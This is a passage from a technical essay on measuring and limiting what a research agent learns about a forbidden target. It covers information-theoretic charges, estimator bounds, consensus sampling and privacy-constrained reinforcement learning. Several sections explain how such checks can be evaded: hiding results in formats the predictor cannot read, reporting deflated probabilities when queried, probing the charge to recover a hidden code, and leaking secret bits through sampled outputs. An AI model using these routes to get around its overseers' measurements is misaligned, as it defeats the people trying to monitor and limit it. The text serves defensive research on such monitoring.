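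### Random and learnable information

Counting the length of the rule is one way to do this, because a rule with the answer built in has to spell the answer out. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, define a pair of measures on this basis. Given some data X and a time limit τ, they look for the program P that gives the shortest total description:

minimize |P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

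Here |P| is the length of the program in bits, and the second term is the average number of bits needed to record the data with the help of the program's predictions. The program must run within the time limit. For the best program, P*, the two terms become separate measures:

S_τ(X) = |P*| and H_τ(X) = E[log₂ 1/P*(X)]

S_τ is the epiplexity, the amount of structure an observer with this much time can learn. H_τ is the time-bounded entropy, the amount of information that still looks random to that observer. A string of coin tosses has high time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity, because no program can predict the tosses better than chance. A repeating pattern such as 010101 has little of either.

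Time-bounded entropy and epiplexity can both rise through computation alone. A pseudorandom generator turns a short random seed into a long string that no fast program can tell from coin tosses. Cryptographers believe such generators exist but haven't proved it. If the seed has 256 bits and the output has a million, the output's ordinary entropy is at most 256 bits, since the seed determines the whole output. Finzi and colleagues prove that its time-bounded entropy, for an observer limited to fast programs, is close to the output's full length. But its epiplexity stays close to a constant, so the generator adds a lot of apparent randomness and very little that the observer could learn.

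They then measured a process that creates something learnable. An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells, each 0 or 1, that all change together at every tick. Each cell's next value depends on its own value and those of its two neighbours, which allows only 256 possible rules. The researchers started rows of 64 cells at random, ran each for 48 ticks and trained language models to predict the last row from the first. The first row determines the last one completely, so the last row has no ordinary entropy for anyone who knows the first and can carry out the calculation. The results for three rules were very different:

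| Rule | Training | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Models soon predicted almost perfectly | Low | Low |
| 30 | Models made no progress | High | Almost none |
| 54 | Models kept improving slowly | Medium | High |

The three rules are about equally simple to write down and take the same number of steps to run, but only rule 54 gave the models much to learn. The amount of computation a research agent does is therefore a poor guide to how much it has found out.

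Finzi and colleagues also discuss AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at chess by playing against itself. It started from the rules and saw no human games. Shannon's theory seems to imply that AlphaZero learned little or nothing, while epiplexity can measure what it learned about openings and tactics.

This also makes epiplexity a poor basis for charging agents for information about a forbidden target. Finzi and colleagues stress that it measures structure whether or not that structure is relevant to any particular task. A charge based on it would be high for an agent that taught itself chess and almost zero for one that decrypted the ten-digit code. The table shows what each measure would count in three cases.

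| Measure | Decrypting the ten-digit code | Learning chess from its rules | Generating pseudorandom digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information about T | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Usable information about T, with rules that can't decrypt | 10 bits | 0 | 0 |
| Time-bounded entropy of the new data | About 10 bits | Some | Very high |
| Epiplexity of the new data | Almost 0 | High | Almost 0 |

Both measures in the last two rows have conditional versions, so one could try to apply them to T by asking how well a fast program can predict T from the agent's records. Suppose the designers draw a new 10-bit code for each of 1,000 runs, or 10,000 bits in all. The best program copies out the codes if the records contain them in plain text, and gives every possible code the same probability if the records contain nothing usable. Both programs are very short, so conditional epiplexity is close to zero whether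 the agent knows every code or none. Conditional time-bounded entropy does distinguish the two cases, which is about 0 bits in the first and about 10,000 bits in the second.

The measure works less well with a single code. A decryption program might be thousands of bits long but save only 10, so the shortest total description would leave the program out and give every code equal odds. The measure would then put the agent's uncertainty at 10 bits even if the agent could easily decrypt the file. Usable information avoids this error because it doesn't count the length of a rule.

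For a lengthy fact that never varies, such as the weakness in HAWK, the sum of the two terms might make a better charge than either one. Before the agent finds the attack, no fast program can derive it from the published design, so the shortest description must include the whole attack, which might take thousands of bits. Once the agent has written the attack in its notes, a short program can copy it, and the sum drops by roughly the length of the attack. The agent would therefore be charged for the 60 hours of work, and nobody would have to imagine other versions of HAWK. But the charge would depend on the length of the attack's description, so a dangerous idea that fits in one line would be charged less than a harmless one that fills a page.

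## Estimating how much the agent has learned

All the charges so far depend on the right probabilities for T after each step. Nobody can calculate these exactly from a real agent's record of search results, program outputs and notes, so the program has to estimate the charge.

The usual method is to train a predictor, Q, that takes in the record and returns a probability for each value of T. For the ten-digit code, the designers run the agent many times with a new code each time, then train Q on the records to assign as much probability as possible to the correct codes. They then compute the charge from Q's probabilities.

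### Why a weak predictor charges too little

The earlier formula for mutual information can also be written as

I(T;O) = H(T) + E[log₂ p(T|O)]

where p(T|O) is the correct posterior. Multiplying and dividing by Q inside the logarithm gives

I(T;O) = H(T) + E[log₂ Q(T|O)] + E[D(p(T|O)‖Q(T|O))]

The last term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the correct beliefs and the predictor's. It is never negative, so dropping it leaves a lower bound:

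I(T;O) ≥ H(T) + E[log₂ Q(T|O)]

This is the Barber–Agakov bound, which *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (Poole, Ozair and colleagues, 2019) compares with its main alternatives. A better predictor brings the bound closer to the true mutual information.

Suppose the record contains the whole code. If Q always gives the right code a probability of 1, the estimate is 10 bits. If Q always gives it 1/32, the estimate is 5 bits, and if Q can't read the file and gives every code 1/1,024, the estimate is zero. The record holds 10 bits in all three cases, so a weak predictor undercharges the agent, which is the unsafe direction. A high estimate shows that the information is there, provided the designers test Q on enough runs that it did not train on, but a low estimate may mean only that Q failed to find the information.

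Poole and colleagues also give an upper bound, which errs in the safe direction:

I(T;O) ≤ E[log₂ (p(O|T)/q(O))]

Here q(O) is a guess at how often each result occurs overall. For the test that is right 90% of the time, the true figure is 0.53 bits. If the designers guess that 70% of results will be yes but the real share is 50%, the bound gives 0.66 bits and the agent is charged slightly too much. The formula also requires p(O|T), the probability of each result under each value of T. *Improving Mutual Information Estimation with Annealed and Energy-Based Bounds* (2023) gives another upper bound that also requires these probabilities. Designers know them for some instruments but not for everything an agent reads.

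### What a sample can prove

Even with an excellent method, the number of runs limits how much learning we can prove. In *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, McAllester and Stratos (2020) prove that no distribution-free lower bound on a Kullback–Leibler divergence can reliably exceed ln N, where N is the number of samples. A bound is distribution-free if it holds with high confidence whatever process produced the data. The limit applies to mutual information because it is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between real pairs of T and O and shuffled pairs.

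With N samples, the limit is ln N nats, which equals log₂ N bits. Certifying 40 bits would therefore take 2⁴⁰ samples, or about 10¹².

This is because rare events can dominate a divergence. If an event has a one-in-N chance of happening on each draw, there is at least a one-in-four chance that N draws will miss it. Suppose one in N of the shuffled pairs actually came from the real pairs. The true divergence would then be at most ln N, but the samples would often look the same as if no real pairs had been mixed in. A bound that is right 99% of the time therefore can't rule out a divergence that small.

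That theorem assumes that someone knows the distribution of the real pairs exactly and can only sample the shuffled ones, a setting McAllester and Stratos call awkward. Their main theorem covers the more natural case, in which someone has N real pairs and knows nothing else. The limit is then 2 ln N + 5 nats. Forty bits is 27.7 nats, so reaching it requires only about 86,000 samples. The number of samples still grows exponentially with the number of bits, and 400 bits would take about 10⁵⁹.

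Neither limit applies to a planted code, because the designers know its distribution. Suppose the code has 40 bits and Q names it correctly in 1,000 fresh runs. To limit how much any single mistake can lower the estimate, the designers average Q's probabilities with a uniform distribution over all codes, which lowers the estimate by 1 bit. A standard confidence interval, which McAllester and Stratos also use, then allows for an error of about 2.1 bits at 99% confidence. So 1,000 runs are enough to certify nearly 37 bits. The ln N limit matters more for a natural hazard whose prior is a guess.

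Designers would usually rather prove that the agent has learned very little. The theorems concern lower bounds on mutual information, but similar reasoning rules out a useful upper bound if nothing is known about how the records arise. If 1,000 runs produce no two records alike and Q does no better than chance, the records may have nothing to do with the code, or each may contain the code encrypted in a way that Q can't break. More runs won't distinguish these cases as long as the records don't repeat, so the only safe upper bound is T's initial entropy.

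McAllester and Stratos make the related point that showing a quantity has high entropy requires showing that no better model could predict it. They compare such results to "proofs of the non-existence of superintelligence".

### Estimators since MINE

Much of the work on neural estimators follows MINE (Mutual Information Neural Estimation, 2018). It trains a network to give high scores to real pairs and low scores to shuffled ones, and converts the scores into an estimate of mutual information. Poole and colleagues point out that this estimate is neither an upper nor a lower bound. McAllester and Stratos found an error in the original proof that MINE needs only a moderate number of samples.

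They also tested several estimators on pairs of 128-dimensional Gaussian variables, X and Y, for which a formula gives the right answer. The contrastive method in the table trains a model to pick out the real partner from a group of candidates. Its estimate can't exceed the logarithm of the group's size, which is 7 bits for 128 candidates. The difference-of-entropies method trains one model to predict X without Y and another to predict X from Y, then subtracts the second model's average log loss from the first's. The table shows their results converted to bits.

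| True information | MINE | Contrastive | Difference of entropies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | 3.7 | 3.9 | 6.0 |
| 26.6 | 13.5 | 7.0 | 26.5 |
| 153.3 | 49.9 | 7.0 | 150.3 |

These figures make the methods look better than they are, because McAllester and Stratos tuned every method to come as close as possible to the known answer. The difference of entropies did best, but it isn't guaranteed to be an upper or a lower bound, because an error in either model can push it up or down. When designers already know H(T), they need only the model that predicts T from the record, and the method becomes the Barber–Agakov bound.

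The same method estimated that pairs of related news articles share about 120 bits of information. For shuffled pairs, it gave −2.4 bits, close to the correct answer of zero. Designers could check a charge in the same way by pairing each record with the code from a different run. An estimate that stays well above zero would indicate a problem.

Newer estimators haven't removed the problem. *NMINE* (2026) still builds on MINE, and its main tests use Gaussian data with one to eight dimensions. *MIST* (2025) trains a network on many artificial datasets whose mutual information is known, and the network gives an uncertainty range with each estimate. The program could charge the top of that range, although the range may be unreliable for data unlike the training sets. *MMG* (2025) tests estimators based on diffusion models, the technique behind many image generators. It finds that an earlier one,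 MINDE, significantly underestimates high mutual information, which would again lead to an undercharge, because its networks smooth over sharp features of the data.

*Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation* (Foresti, Franzese and colleagues, 2026) compares three broad families of estimators on synthetic data and images. Each family beats the others in some settings, and none is best overall. The paper also lists obstacles that come partly from the problem itself, including numerical instability and sensitivity to small amounts of noise. An agent's records are text and code, so these results are only a rough guide. When T has only a few possible values, a language model that reads the record and gives each value a probability seems a more natural choice than a general-purpose estimator.

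### A zero estimate for real information

Training the agent to reduce its charge makes the estimate less reliable. In *Privacy-Constrained Policies via Mutual Information Regularized Policy Gradients*, Cundy and Ermon give an example from a simulation of a moving particle. At each step, the policy pushes the particle in one of four directions while random forces disturb it. The policy earns more reward when the particle is near the centre. One of the particle's coordinates, u, is secret, and an observer tries to infer it from a single push.

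Cundy and Ermon penalized the policy for the information its pushes revealed about u. They estimated this information with a neural network that predicted a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) for u from the push. Training drove the estimated information to zero. They then measured the information with a kernel density estimate, which builds the shape of a distribution from the data without assuming a bell curve. By that measure, the information rose at later steps as the distribution of u became less Gaussian.

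A Gaussian predictor can miss information entirely. Suppose the policy pushes left and right equally often. After a left push, u is −1 or +1 with equal probability. After a right push, u is 0 with probability 3/4, and −2 or +2 with probability 1/8 each. Both distributions have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so the predictor fits the same Gaussian to both and estimates 0 bits. The true figure is 1 bit, because the two pushes never produce the same value of u.

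The experiment is one simple simulation that measures what an observer learns, not what the agent knows, and the kernel estimate has errors of its own. But the same thing could easily happen to a charge for learning. Suppose there are 100 ways of doing a research task, and each reveals 5 bits about T. The predictor measures 99 of them correctly but gives zero for the other, in which the agent stores its results in a format the predictor can't read. Over randomly chosen runs, the average error is only 0.05 bits. But training favours methods that keep the reward and lower the charge, so the agent ends up using the unreadable format, where the error is 5 bits, even if it doesn't intend to deceive.

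A lower bound works much better for training that tries to increase information than for training that tries to limit it. Raising the bound guarantees at least that much information, but the actual amount can stay high when the bound falls. Poole and colleagues note that methods for limiting information often use upper bounds, but those require the result probabilities, which designers of a research agent usually lack.

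Cundy and Ermon retrained their predictor on the agent's latest behaviour at every iteration, which helps, but it still failed because it could represent only bell curves. They suggest using a more flexible predictor. Designers could also reserve a different kind of predictor for audits, as was done here with the kernel estimate. But if they kept discarding agents that failed the audit and training new ones, they would gradually select for agents for which the audit is also wrong.

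### Information gain at every turn

Several recent methods for training language agents already estimate what an agent learns at each turn, but they reward the agent for learning. *Information Gain-based Policy Optimization* introduced a reward equal to the rise in the agent's probability of giving the correct answer. If a search result raises that probability from 10% to 40%, the search earns 0.3. Unlike a single reward for the final answer, these rewards show which searches helped.

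In logarithmic form, the gain at turn t is

gₜ = log₂ Q(y|o₁,…,oₜ) − log₂ Q(y|o₁,…,oₜ₋₁)

where y is the correct answer and o₁ to oₜ are the results so far. The gains add up to the log-ratio between the last probability and the first. With planted codes, the average total over many runs is the Barber–Agakov estimate, provided that Q starts with the right prior.

Reversing the sign of this reward would turn it into a charge. This is an inference, since none of the language-agent papers here proposes it for hazards. Outside language agents, Cundy and Ermon's penalty already has this form. It charges the policy for the log-ratio between the predictor's probability of the secret with the action and without it.

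The methods differ in whose probabilities they use. *A2TGPO* (Chen, Zong et al., 2026) uses those of the agent in training, which seems the natural choice for measuring what the agent knows. But the same network produces both the agent's actions and the probabilities that determine its charge. Training could therefore teach the agent to give the right answer a low probability when the program queries it, while leaving it able to use that answer elsewhere. *A2TGPO* treats the gain as a fixed number when updating the network, so the update doesn't directly push the measured probability, but that probability could still shift as a side effect.

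Their gain isn't in bits either. They average the probability over the pieces of the answer, so that long answers don't automatically look improbable. If the model produces the ten-digit binary code one digit at a time and initially gives each digit even odds, the averaged probability is 1/2 instead of 1/1,024. Learning the whole code then gives a gain of 0.5, the same as learning one binary digit. They also rescale the gains by comparing runs with each other. After rescaling, gains of 9, 10 and 11 bits would look the same as gains of 0.09, 0.10 and 0.11, so a budget would need the raw figures.

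*CIGPO* (Dou, 2026) uses a frozen copy of a language model as the reference predictor, mainly so that the reward is reproducible and doesn't drift as the agent changes. If a frozen model is used to set a charge, the agent also can't lower the charge by changing its own stated beliefs. But the agent may improve during training until it understands evidence that the frozen model can't.

In Dou's experiment, a model with 3 billion parameters answered questions by choosing documents to read. The total gain averaged 4.06 nats (5.9 bits) in runs that ended with a correct answer, and 2.10 nats (3.0 bits) in properly formatted runs that ended with a wrong answer. The measure is therefore somewhat related to useful learning, although easier questions could also explain the gap. The gain in runs with wrong answers suggests that agents often found relevant evidence but failed to use it. A charge would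 count that evidence, which seems sensible because the agent might use it later.

The reward also worked as a training signal. The agent's score for overlap with the correct answer rose from 0.252 to 0.518, while training on the final answer alone eventually collapsed into garbled output. However, Dou suspects that any varied reward for the intermediate turns might have prevented the collapse. Each method was also trained only once, so the result is weak evidence that measuring information made the difference.

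*InfoPO* (Kong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much the agent learned from feedback without using a correct answer. After each turn, the method computes the probability of the agent's actual next action given the feedback it received, then replaces the feedback with the words "No information found" and computes the probability of the same action again. The reward is the average difference in log-probability. The paper proves that, on average, an idealized version of this reward equals the mutual information between the feedback and the next action, given the earlier history. The idealized version compares against an average over all the feedback the agent might have received, which a fixed phrase can only approximate.

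This measures information about anything that affects the next action. Reversing its sign would charge an agent for reading a weather report that changed its plans, but might charge nothing if the agent read the code and carried on as before. The measure would suit a general limit on learning better than a limit on learning about a named target.

| Method | What it tracks | Needs the correct answer? | How a charge could be too low |
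|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own probabilities | The agent's probability for the correct answer | Yes | The agent can use the answer but gives it a low probability when the program asks |
| Frozen reference model | Another model's probability for the correct answer | Yes | The agent understands evidence that the other model can't |
| Masked observation | The agent's probability for its next action | No | The agent learns the answer but doesn't act on it yet |

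Kong and colleagues also prove that an agent needs a minimum amount of information to identify a hidden intent reliably. The underlying inequality also limits how often an agent with a given amount of information can succeed. If an agent's evidence contains at most 3 bits about one of 1,024 equally likely codes, the agent can name the right code at most about 40% of the time. A cap in bits therefore limits the agent's chance of success, but only if the estimate of how much it has learned isn't too low.

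### When nobody has the answer key

Most of these rewards can't be calculated without the correct answer. *Information Gain-based Rollout Policy Optimization* (2026), which uses information gain to decide which partial runs to continue during training, describes this as a limitation for open-ended tasks. Charging for information about an undiscovered hazard has the same problem.

One substitute is the posterior shift in Q's probabilities, which requires only a list of possible answers. Unlike a lower bound, it can overstate what the agent has learned, because it doesn't compare Q's probabilities with the truth. If Q assigns all its probability to a wrong code, the posterior shift is 10 bits, although the agent may have learned nothing. If Q can't interpret the evidence, the shift is zero whatever the agent has learned. Designers could test Q on planted targets first, but good results there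 might not carry over to a real hazard.

Another is a set of proxy questions with known answers, such as WMDP, with the limitations described earlier.

When an answer key exists, the charge can reveal the answer to the agent. Suppose the agent writes "the code is number 17" in its notes and then sees the resulting charge. A reference predictor that relies on the notes will raise its probability for number 17, so the charge will jump if the guess is right and fall if it is wrong. The agent could therefore find the code by writing down guesses. Hiding the charges during a run would prevent this. Scoring only the evidence, and not the agent's notes, would also prevent it, but that would miss anything the agent had worked out by thinking.

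### Limits that need no estimate

Designers can avoid estimating anything if they restrict what reaches the agent. A channel that returns one of M possible messages carries at most log₂ M bits per use, so a laboratory that reports only pass or fail can reveal at most 1 bit about T per experiment. This holds however clever the agent is and whether or not any predictor can read its records. But the limit covers information on every subject, so an agent with a 3-bit allowance could ask only three yes/no questions, even if none of them concerned T.

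*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) offers a more selective limit for the outputs of language models. Its method combines several models and assumes that some number, s, of them are safe, without knowing which. In each round, it picks a model at random, draws an output from it, and computes the probability each model assigns to that output. It accepts the output with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest of these probabilities divided by the average of all of them. If it accepts nothing after R rounds, it returns no answer.

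Suppose there are three models, two of them safe. If all three give an output a probability of 1%, the method always accepts it. If the safe models each give it 1% and the third gives it 40%, the acceptance probability is 1% divided by 14%, or about 7%. An output that carries a secret message from one model will usually look like the second case.

Kalai and colleagues prove that an unsafe model can leak at most log₂(R+1) bits through each answer, beyond what the safe models would reveal anyway. This is because the method behaves exactly as if the safe models had drawn R candidates and the unsafe ones had influenced only which candidate, if any, was returned. That leaves R+1 possible outcomes, counting no answer. With R = 4, the limit is about 2.3 bits.

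A test of consensus sampling used three image sources, one of which hid a fictitious 20-digit credit card number in each picture. Choosing a source at random would release a hidden number a third of the time. Consensus sampling released none in 30 trials, and the share of trials with no answer fell from 37% at R = 1 to zero at R = 4. The test was easy because the two ordinary sources were the same model, so they agreed perfectly, and the third source gave its own image a probability of 1, which made it stand out. With only 30 trials, the true failure rate could be as high as 12%.

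A research agent could use this method when it consults other models. If the safe models had never learned T, like those O'Brien and colleagues trained on filtered data, a model that knew the code could pass on at most 2.3 bits per answer. This application is an inference, and it has a serious weakness because the leaks accumulate. Five answers could carry 11.5 bits, enough for the whole code, so the designers would also have to limit the number of consultations.

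The safe models must also overlap, meaning that they give similar probabilities to the same outputs. Kalai and colleagues warn that even harmless language models may overlap very little, especially over long answers, in which case the method mostly returns nothing. Short factual answers and chemical formulas should work better. The method also needs the probability that each source gives to an output, which a laboratory experiment doesn't provide. The limit would therefore apply to what the agent learns from other models but not to what it learns from experiments.

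## Training an agent under the charge and what it gives up

Once designers can estimate the charge, they can train an agent to keep it low. The closest worked examples are two privacy systems that train an agent to do something useful while hiding a secret. Both limit what an outside observer learns, but neither charges the agent for what it learns itself.

### Choosing readings under a limit

Erdemir and colleagues trained the agent mentioned earlier, which shares wearable-device readings with a service provider. They trained it to reveal the wearer's activity but hide a habit such as smoking. The agent bases each choice on a table of probabilities for every combination of activity and habit, given the readings shared so far. Each new reading updates the table by Bayes' rule.

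At each step, the agent can share another reading, which costs 1, or stop and let the provider name the most likely activity. Stopping costs k times the probability that the provider is wrong. The Bellman equation gives the lowest expected cost, V, from any set of beliefs β:

V(β) = min{1 + min E[V(β′)], k(1 − max β(u))}

Here β′ is the set of beliefs after the next reading, β(u) is the probability of activity u, and the inner minimum runs over the sensors. The agent compares the cost of stopping now with the cost of one more reading plus the costs likely to follow it. If k is 50 and the provider is 80% sure of the activity, stopping costs 10. A reading certain to make the provider 90% sure would lower the total to 6, so the agent should share it.

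To protect the secret, the system treats any state where the provider's confidence in a habit reaches a limit as forbidden, and gives the agent a very large penalty for entering it. Because the equation includes future penalties, the agent also learns to avoid readings that would leave it close to the limit with no safe way to continue. The penalty should ideally be infinite, but in practice it is a large finite number, so training discourages crossing the limit but can't rule it out. A second version of the system limits information instead of confidence, by keeping a running total of the expected charges.

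There are infinitely many possible sets of beliefs, so Erdemir and colleagues approximated the solution with actor-critic training, which uses two neural networks. The critic estimates the cost still to come, and the actor gives the probability of choosing each sensor or stopping. After each step, the program adds the cost just incurred to the critic's new estimate and compares the sum with the critic's old estimate. If the sum is lower, training makes the actor more likely to repeat that choice. Training also uses the difference to correct the critic's estimates.

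They first tested this on artificial sensors with known error rates, each good at telling different answers apart. With a looser limit, the agent shared readings for longer and the provider became surer of the useful answer. They then used recordings from a smartwatch with four sensors. The activity was sitting, standing or walking, and the habit was smoking, drinking or neither. Nobody knew these sensors' error rates, so one neural network learned to estimate the beliefs and another acted as the provider. The table gives some of the results.

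| Limit | Average readings shared | Provider names the activity | Provider names the habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence, 65% | 5.6 | 77.4% | 46.2% |
| Confidence, 80% | 7.2 | 78.4% | 54.3% |
| Confidence, 95% | 8.6 | 85.3% | 65.3% |
| Information, 0.75 | 4.3 | 42.7% | 38.3% |
| Information, 1 | 6.3 | 65.0% | 56.5% |
| Information, 1.25 | 6.7 | 87.1% | 68.6% |

Choosing sensors at random left only a small gap between the last two columns, so the training clearly worked. The confidence limit did better than the information limit when the limits were tight. At the settings where the provider named the habit about 55% of the time, it named the activity 78% of the time under the confidence limit and 65% under the information limit. With looser limits, the two did about equally well. Both versions may look better than they are, because the network that played the provider learned from randomly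 chosen readings. A network trained on the agent's own choices might have found out more.

A table of beliefs is manageable for nine combinations but not for a quantity that can take any value. Yu, Zhou and Yang (2026), in *Parameter Privacy-Preserving Data Sharing*, replace the table with a large set of weighted guesses, which they update after each release of data. They derive an upper bound on the information these guesses contain about the secret and train against this bound. The bound is safe only if the guesses represent the true beliefs well.

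### A step that makes the secret irrelevant

*Privacy-Constrained Policies via Mutual Information Regularized Policy Gradients* penalizes an agent for revealing a secret instead of limiting how much it can reveal. In Cundy and Ermon's simplest task, a virtual assistant connects its owner to websites over ten steps. The secret is which of four internet addresses the owner has. Each address has a matching server that gives a reward of 1, while the other three servers give 0.5. The assistant can also spend a step activating a VPN, a service that hides the address. That step earns no reward, but every server gives 0.9 afterwards.

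Without a charge, the assistant always picked the matching server, so each choice revealed the address. The average information per choice was 1.38 nats, or about 2 bits, the maximum for four possible addresses. Trained with a charge, the assistant gave up some reward early by activating the VPN, which made the address irrelevant to every later choice. It then used the same server every time, whatever the address. The information fell to 0.0047 nats, and the total reward fell from 10 to 8.1. Always using one server without the VPN would also have hidden the address, but the average total reward would have been 6.25.

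Cundy and Ermon compared this with a method based on differential privacy, which adds random noise so that an output depends only slightly on any one piece of protected data. At its highest noise level, that method still revealed 0.11 nats per choice and earned a reward of 7.5, while theirs revealed 0.004 nats and earned 8.10. The comparison is weak evidence about differential privacy in general, because the other method was built to hide the agent's reward function, not its owner's address, and it made choices more random without planning ahead.

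The charge also applies to each choice separately, as if a different observer saw each one. Revealing the same address ten times therefore counts as about 20 bits, although the address holds only 2. If the assistant were choosing only between revealing the address throughout and using the VPN, it would choose the VPN at any charge above 0.095 per bit. A charge that followed the chain rule would count the address once and would have to exceed 0.95 per bit to have the same effect, so designers can't copy a per-bit charge from one way of counting to another.

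In another of their experiments, an agent moved a service centre towards a client whose starting position depended on a secret group membership. With a high charge on the first step only, the agent moved the centre the same way for both groups, even though this lowered its reward for one of them. Its next move, which carried no charge, revealed a lot about the group. A research agent charged for running experiments but not for reading files would have the same reason to learn from the files instead.

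Hiding a secret from someone who sees the whole run is harder. When Cundy and Ermon penalized the information that the full sequence of actions and non-secret facts gave about the secret, it fell only from about 0.45 nats to 0.35. This observer can see the client's position, which already gives a hint about the group.

### What carries over to an agent's own learning

The wearable-device system could carry over to research agents almost unchanged, with the agent choosing experiments instead of sensors. In the original system, neither the agent nor the provider knows the true activity or habit, and both base their beliefs on the same readings. If we remove the provider and let the agent keep the readings, the same equation limits what the agent may believe about a forbidden target. This is an inference, and real research has far more possible answers and much less predictable instruments.

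In the connection task, the assistant knows the address from the start, so it would incur no charge for learning it. But suppose looking up the address were a separate step with a charge of 2 bits. The assistant could then avoid the charge by activating the VPN without looking up the address. Similarly, a research agent might develop a treatment that works against every strain of a disease without finding out which strain is present.

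Some privacy methods have no counterpart for an agent charged for its own learning. In *Single- and Multi-Agent Private Active Sensing*, Stamatelis, Kanatas and colleagues (2024) train an agent to find out which sensors in a network are near an anomaly while keeping an eavesdropper unsure. The agent can read each sensor in several ways. One gives both parties a wrong reading 12.5% of the time, and another gives the agent a wrong reading 20% of the time and the eavesdropper 40%. For a yes/no fact at even odds, switching from the first to the second cuts the eavesdropper's information from 0.46 bits per reading to 0.03, while the agent still gets 0.28. The agent can thus find the sensors near the anomaly almost as well as before. This method depends on the agent getting more information than the eavesdropper, but an agent charged for its own learning has no second party to gain an advantage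 over.

### How much useful research is lost

Suppose the agent has a harmless question, U, whose answer is six random binary digits, or 6 bits. The first two are also the first two digits of the forbidden ten-digit code, T. Someone who knew T would still lack the other four digits, so H(U|T) is 4 bits.

If the agent may learn at most 1 bit about T, it can learn at most 5 bits about U. To see why, let O be everything the agent observes. O reveals at least as much about U and T together as it does about U alone:

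I(U;O) ≤ I(U,T;O)

The chain rule splits the right-hand side:

I(U,T;O) = I(T;O) + I(U;O|T)

The last term is what O reveals about U to someone who already knows T, which can't exceed the uncertainty that person has left, H(U|T). Therefore

I(U;O) ≤ I(T;O) + H(U|T)

With the numbers above, this is 1 + 4 = 5 bits. The loss is small because the overlap is small. The next table keeps the 1-bit budget and varies the overlap.

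| Bits of U shared with T | Most the agent can learn about U |
|---|---|
| 0 | 6 bits |
| 2 | 5 bits |
| 5 | 2 bits |
| 6 | 1 bit |

The agent may not be able to reach this upper bound. To learn 5 bits, it needs experiments that reveal the harmless digits separately from the shared ones. If the only available experiment reveals all six digits at once, its charge is 2 bits, so a strict 1-bit cap forbids it and the agent learns nothing about U.

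Correlations can limit what the agent learns even more than shared digits do. Suppose U and T are both yes/no questions at even odds and their answers match 90% of the time. With a budget of zero, the formula seems to allow 0.47 bits about U. But if the evidence bears on T only through U, anything that changes the agent's belief about U also changes its belief about T, so the agent can learn nothing about U. *Information Bottleneck under Perfect Privacy* (2026), which studies how much useful information can be released without leaking any of a secret, likewise warns that a problem can have zero-leakage solutions even when none of them is useful.

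The randomized-response scheme from Glukhov and colleagues, which sometimes replaces the real answer with an empty reply, gives up more. The share of real answers is the permitted expected leakage, ε, divided by the most any question could leak. For our six digits, with ε at 1 bit and a worst case of 2 bits, the agent gets a real answer half the time and learns an average of 3 bits about U instead of 5.

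Under this scheme, nobody has to work out which part of an answer is dangerous. But every question gets the share that the worst question requires. If some question could reveal all ten digits of the code, the share falls to 1/10, and a harmless six-digit answer with no connection to T yields only 0.6 bits on average.

Glukhov and colleagues also prove a ceiling for any scheme that limits their one-sided charge. It has nearly the same form as the bound above, with one addition:

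usefulness ≤ ε + H(U|T) + information about harmless answers to T

The last term is there because ε doesn't limit that kind of information, which could still help the agent with its other work. When there are several forbidden questions, the lowest of their ceilings applies, so adding a question can reduce what the agent may learn but never increase it.

How much useful and forbidden knowledge overlap depends on the subject. The overlap is small in the smartwatch recordings. They include no walking while drinking, so a provider that learns the wearer is walking can rule out drinking. If the eight recorded combinations were equally common, identifying the activity perfectly would reveal 0.12 bits about the habit.

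Cundy and Ermon simulate a more serious case, food assistance, using 5,304 survey records from Washington, D.C. Without a privacy constraint, the agent gave assistance only to households below the poverty line. Income is correlated with race in these records, so the agent's decisions revealed something about race. The agent trained to hide race had to act partly at random and targeted the assistance less precisely, though the final spread of incomes didn't change much.

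The broadest objection is the earlier one that general-purpose methods, such as a faster way to invert matrices, also help with the forbidden target. Under mutual information, the method carries no charge, because a theorem about matrices is no evidence about a randomly chosen code. The objection does apply to measures that count what an agent can work out by thinking, and the HAWK case showed why designers might need such a measure. If they exempt general methods, the agent may later use them to derive T from facts it already holds, but charging for them deprives the agent of tools it needs for most of its legitimate work. The bound above is for mutual information, so it can't be used to estimate that loss.

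### Price or cap

The six-digit example also shows how a charge and a cap lead to different behaviour. Suppose the agent earns a reward of 1 for each digit of U and can learn the digits one at a time. The four harmless digits carry no charge, so it always learns them. Whether it also learns the two shared digits depends on which rule applies.

| Rule | Digits of U learned | Bits learned about T |
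|---|---|---|
| No charge | 6 | 2 |
| Price of 0.9 per bit | 6 | 2 |
| Price of 1.1 per bit | 4 | 0 |
| Cap of 1 bit | 5 | 1 |

The agent learns both shared digits when the charge is below 1 and neither when it is above 1. At exactly 1 it is indifferent, so no charge reliably makes it learn only one digit. Some charge still corresponds to a 1-bit budget, but at that charge several policies are equally good, and only some of them stay within the budget.

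The charge's effect also depends on how much the research is worth. If each digit earns 3 instead of 1, an agent facing a charge of 1.1 learns both shared digits, while a capped agent still stops after one. However, a cap doesn't discourage learning for small gains. If a shared digit earns only 0.01, the capped agent learns it anyway, because unused budget is worth nothing. A charge of 0.02 would have prevented that. Designers could combine the two, with a cap to limit the total and a small charge to discourage learning about T for trivial gains.

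Erdemir, Dragotti and Gündüz (2021), in *Active Privacy-Utility Trade-off Against a Hypothesis Testing Adversary*, built an earlier version of their system, in which the agent is designed to use its whole allowance. It shares readings until the observer's confidence in the secret reaches the limit, and only then gets its reward, which depends on how sure the observer is of the useful answer. With a 65% limit, the trained agent shared about 105 readings before reaching it, while agents that chose sensors at random shared three or four. With a 95% limit, the trained agent shared about 780. Because every run ended at the limit even after training, designers should set the cap at an amount they would accept in every run, and not treat it as an emergency ceiling that the agent will seldom reach.

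A capped agent also has to decide when to use its budget. *The Right to Be Forgotten under Correlation* (2026), which concerns the redaction of related data, treats the permitted leakage as a budget and gives a Bellman equation for its value. The value of the budget now is the reward from what one reveals today plus the value of what remains for tomorrow. Suppose a research agent has 1 bit left. It could use the bit now for a reward of 1, or wait for a question that has an even chance of offering a reward of 3. Waiting is worth 1.5 on average, so it should wait. The agent can plan like this only if it knows how much budget remains, and it can't know that if the charges appear only at the end of the run.

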